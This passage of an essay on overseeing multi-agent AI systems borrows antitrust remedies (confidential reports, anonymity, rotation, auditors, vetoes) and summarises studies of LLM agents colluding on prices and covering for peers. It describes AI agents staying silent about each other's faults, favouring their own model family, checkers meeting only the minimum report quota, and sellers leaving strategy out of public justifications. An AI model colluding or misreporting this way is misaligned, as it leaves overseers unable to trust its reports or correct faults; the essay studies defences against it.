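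An overseer who suspects A and B of not reporting each other can separate them. If she is wrong, she loses some efficiency but punishes nobody. To do this, she must control both agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. An overseer can make all the changes described below on her own only in the first kind.

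### Keeping reports confidential

Cartel members need to know whether the others are keeping to the deal. In an open auction, they can see each other's bids and punish a deviation immediately. Idowu and colleagues note that antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids instead, because a member can then undercut the cartel without being detected immediately.

Authorities also limit what firms tell each other. In 2016 the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements. It made them stop publishing price intentions that they weren't bound to follow, but didn't fine them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, RealPage's settlement also bars it from calling landlords to collect non-public data for its recommendations and from hosting discussions among them about pricing strategies.

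In code review, the equivalent is for B to report faults privately to the engineers. The earlier reporting example shows how much this could help. In that example, an agent gains g = 1 by cutting a corner and b = 3 by reporting the other, and silence holds if δ is at least 0.75. This assumed that the reported agent always finds out it was reported. Suppose instead that it finds out with probability d.

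An agent that reports once gains b. With probability d, the other agent finds out and the pact ends, which costs the reporter g in every later round. Those losses are worth

g × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = gδ/(1 − δ).

With probability 1 − d, the other agent learns nothing and the pact continues. Silence therefore holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

d × gδ/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

Dividing both sides by gd gives

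δ/(1 − δ) ≥ b/(gd).

When d is 1, the right-hand side is 3 and the threshold is 0.75, as before. When d is 0.25, the right-hand side is 12, so δ must be at least 12/13, or about 0.92. The threshold is the same for an agent that reports secretly in every round until the other finds out.

Confidentiality also makes rewards more effective. For agents with δ at 0.9, a reward had to exceed 9 to break the pact when reports were open, which was more than the overseer could safely offer. With d at 0.25, any reward above 2.25 is enough. Delay has a similar effect. If A learns of B's reports only after four rounds, B can collect four rewards before the pact ends, so the agents will stay silent only if δ is at least 0.93.

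But A usually has to know about a bug to fix it. If B is A's only reviewer, A also knows who reported it, and an immediate penalty would reveal the report too. The engineers could delay the penalty, ask another agent to fix the bug, or combine B's findings with those of other reviewers and automatic tests. A might still guess who reported it. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may also find unintended channels, such as the timing or order of their actions.

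Confidentiality helps only if fear of retaliation is what keeps the checker quiet. It won't help B see a bug it would otherwise miss.

### Hiding who wrote the work

An overseer can also hide the worker's identity from the checker. After the first peer-preservation results, *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) proposed this for TRUST, a system that rates political statements. Three AI "advocates" score each statement from different standpoints, and a supervisor combines their scores. Dietrich would remove model names from everything these components read about each other, then restore them in the records so that humans could trace each decision. The advocates' roles would stay visible, because the supervisor needs to know which one is meant to be critical. Dietrich also assumed that writing style would reveal little about which model had written a text.

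Dietrich had not yet tested the idea, but did so in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026). Three teams each used a single model and a fourth mixed three models. Each team rated 30 statements five times in each version of the experiment. When the advocates disagreed, they read each other's scores and reasons and could revise their own. Dietrich measured how far each advocate moved towards the others.

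Hiding names only during this exchange made almost no difference. When Dietrich also hid the name of the model that had checked the facts, conformity fell by 0.03 to 0.09 in the single-model teams and rose by 0.03 in the mixed team. Conformity with names visible ranged from about 0.2 to 0.65. Dietrich concludes that hiding some names can mask biases that cancel each other out.

The pattern could also be due to chance, since none of the differences was statistically significant. Dietrich ran the version with visible names twice under the same conditions, and the Gemini team's conformity differed by 0.06 between the two runs, which is more than it changed when names were hidden. The experiment also doesn't show whether anonymity makes a checker report more faults, because it measured conformity.

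Labels had a clearer effect in *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which had language models answer questions, read a peer's answer and then answer again. When the two answers differed, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted the peer's answer more often than it kept its own, with a gap of 0.608 between the two rates. Removing the labels identifying whose answer was whose reduced the gap to 0.024.

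Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to judge sets of story ideas that they or other models had selected from a list. The models had not written the ideas, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had selected a set. Judges scored sets labelled as their own selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than sets labelled as another model's, whichever model had selected them. Without labels, the judges showed no general preference for their own selections after the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets.

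An overseer might not notice such a bias by reading reviews. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels naming a source swayed judges, which almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations. Unlabelled work may not be treated neutrally, because the judges favoured work labelled as human, then work labelled as a language model's, then work of unknown origin. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also found that having no informative label was often worse than having either of those labels. Anonymous review could therefore make checkers stricter with everyone and produce more false alarms.

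Removing names doesn't remove writing style, which can still reveal which model wrote a text. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), Dietrich asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of four models had written each anonymised analysis. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and 99.6% of the time after seeing 40 labelled examples. Without examples, Llama 3.3 did no better than guessing. Dietrich also cites a study in which a trained classifier identified which of five models had written a piece of code 95.4% of the time. Paraphrasing might disguise the author of a text, but rewriting code could introduce bugs.

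These tests identify a model, but an agent returning a favour has to identify a particular partner. If ten agents run on the same model, style may not reveal which of them wrote a change. Anonymity should therefore work better against a pact between two agents than against favouritism towards a whole family of models, though it does nothing if A and B are the only agents on the project.

### New partners and new checkers

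Regulators rotate their staff so that nobody gets too close to the firms they supervise. An overseer can reassign agents far more often. Suppose she has ten agents and pairs them at random in every round. B then meets A in one round out of nine on average, so B risks less by reporting A. In the formula above, 1/9 replaces d, the right-hand side becomes 27, and B stays silent only if δ is at least 0.96.

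This works only if B's later partners don't learn what it did. If all ten agents can read a log of reports, each of them can stop cutting corners with B and start reporting B, which brings the threshold back down to 0.75. Rotation therefore needs confidential reports as well. It also loses the knowledge of a checker that has reviewed A's code for months and learned where A tends to go wrong. The overseer could keep some of that knowledge by passing on notes about the code that don't mention who reported whom.

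She can also bring in new checkers, much as a competition authority encourages new firms to enter a market. Idowu and colleagues describe the French mobile market, where three operators had avoided offering low-cost plans that would take customers from their more expensive ones. When a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, all three launched budget brands.

Garra tested entry and two other remedies, using DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers in the market where the competitive price is 1.47. One group of sellers was warned that someone was monitoring the market. For a second group, a program deducted expected damages from profits, based on how high prices were and how long they had stayed above the competitive level. These sellers saw their reduced profits but not the rule. To test entry, a third group faced an additional seller that set random prices centred on 1.47. The table covers the instructions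 that had produced the higher prices, with seven runs per row. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.47 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random entrant | 1.33 | 1.38 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

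By the end, the damages averaged less than 5% of profits, and Garra found no clear sign in the sellers' plans that they had noticed a regulator. The entrant lowered prices most, but it also took customers from the other two sellers, so some of the effect is ordinary competition. Prices fell below the competitive level, which an authority might not want. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one model and few runs.

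An extra seller doesn't always end high prices. Lee and Park found that all three proprietary models they tested stayed collusive when a third seller joined. Their third seller could adapt to the others, while Garra's entrant ignored them and so couldn't learn to collude. A new checker might also learn to be lenient if it began by reading months of lenient reviews. The overseer could have it review some work before it sees those reviews, though it would then lack useful context.

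### Models from different developers

Authorities block some mergers to keep competitors under separate ownership. The nearest equivalent for an overseer is to use agents from different developers. Idowu and colleagues recommend this because copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same behaviour without communicating. Different models may also catch problems that the others miss, although many of their errors overlap.

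In the pricing experiments, however, mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Dietrich recommends mixed teams because the mixed team reached agreement in 61% of cases where advocates first disagreed, compared with 30 to 45% for the single-model teams. More agreement isn't necessarily better for an overseer, since a checker that gives way too easily will withdraw valid objections. The mixed team also conformed more than the all-Claude team.

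A model from a second developer may be worse at the job, and the company has to trust another supplier with its code. If the two models share one record of reports, they can still retaliate against each other.

### Auditors and the power to intervene

Large construction projects sometimes employ "probity advisers", who attend procurement meetings only to check that nobody makes side deals. An overseer could similarly use an auditor that writes no code and whose rewards don't depend on how quickly changes go live. Idowu and colleagues would also separate the human roles, so that a team responsible for improving the agents' performance doesn't set the threshold for investigating them. An auditor may keep quiet to avoid losing a client, as Acemoglu's did, so whoever runs the worker shouldn't be able to replace the auditor.

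An independent auditor can still miss faults, so it needs to be tested with planted faults, like any other checker. The overseer must also decide what it may do when it finds a problem. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, 2026) compared three kinds of regulator in a market with two language-model sellers, one that only logged what the sellers did, one that had them revise a price once, and one that vetoed the price.

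The best option depended on the model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive benchmark, while the single revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the benchmark under all three options. The sellers' notes suggest that they interpreted the rule differently. GPT-5.4 mini treated the price cap as a limit and stayed just under it, DeepSeek treated it as a target to beat by cutting prices further, and Claude wrote as if it had found the right price on its own.

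A checker that has to report 60% of planted faults might also aim for the minimum and report only 61%. An overseer should therefore test an intervention on the model she uses, and test it again when she replaces that model.

She also can't rely on the agent's account of how it understands the rule. Anto and Vazquez compared the sellers' private notes, their public justifications and a standard disclosure flag that the sellers filled in. The sellers sometimes left strategic reasoning that was in their notes out of their public justifications, and sometimes the strategy didn't appear even in the notes. The flag was the clearest of the three, but none was reliable.

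A veto gives the auditor the most control over a single change, but every mistaken veto delays good work. In code review, the overseer could allow vetoes only for changes that are hard to reverse, such as those to the refund system, and use logging or requests for revision for other changes.

### What is lost when agents can't see each other

Agents also use what they know about each other in ways that help the overseer. In Vaid's experiments, honest warnings in the team's chat reduced cheating, and an overseer who closed the chat to prevent collusion would lose them. Idowu and colleagues add that limits on communication can make it harder for agents to report collusion and can scatter the evidence an auditor needs.

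Hiding agents' effort from each other can also make it harder to keep them working. In the earlier example based on Glover and Xue's model, two agents on joint pay keep each other working because each sees whether the other shirks. An agent that shirks gains 0.16 in that round, but loses 0.44 in every later round if its partner notices and both then shirk for good. Both keep working if δ is at least 0.27 when the partner always notices, but δ must be at least 0.59 when the partner notices only a quarter of the time.

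However, agents that agree not to report each other need to find out when one of them does, whereas agents that keep each other working need to see each other's work. The overseer can therefore hide the reports and leave the work visible. Agents can also keep warning each other about a faulty test in the chat, since those warnings needn't mention who reported whom. Hiding names does more harm to useful cooperation, because an agent that doesn't know whose poor work it has seen can't respond to that agent.

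Even a measure that obscured reports and effort equally could do more good than harm. In these two examples, with δ at 0.9, silence breaks down once an agent has less than a 33% chance of learning about a report, but agents on joint pay keep each other working as long as each has at least a 4% chance of noticing that the other has shirked. The bonuses and rewards are invented, so an overseer would have to experiment to find the safe range for her own agents.
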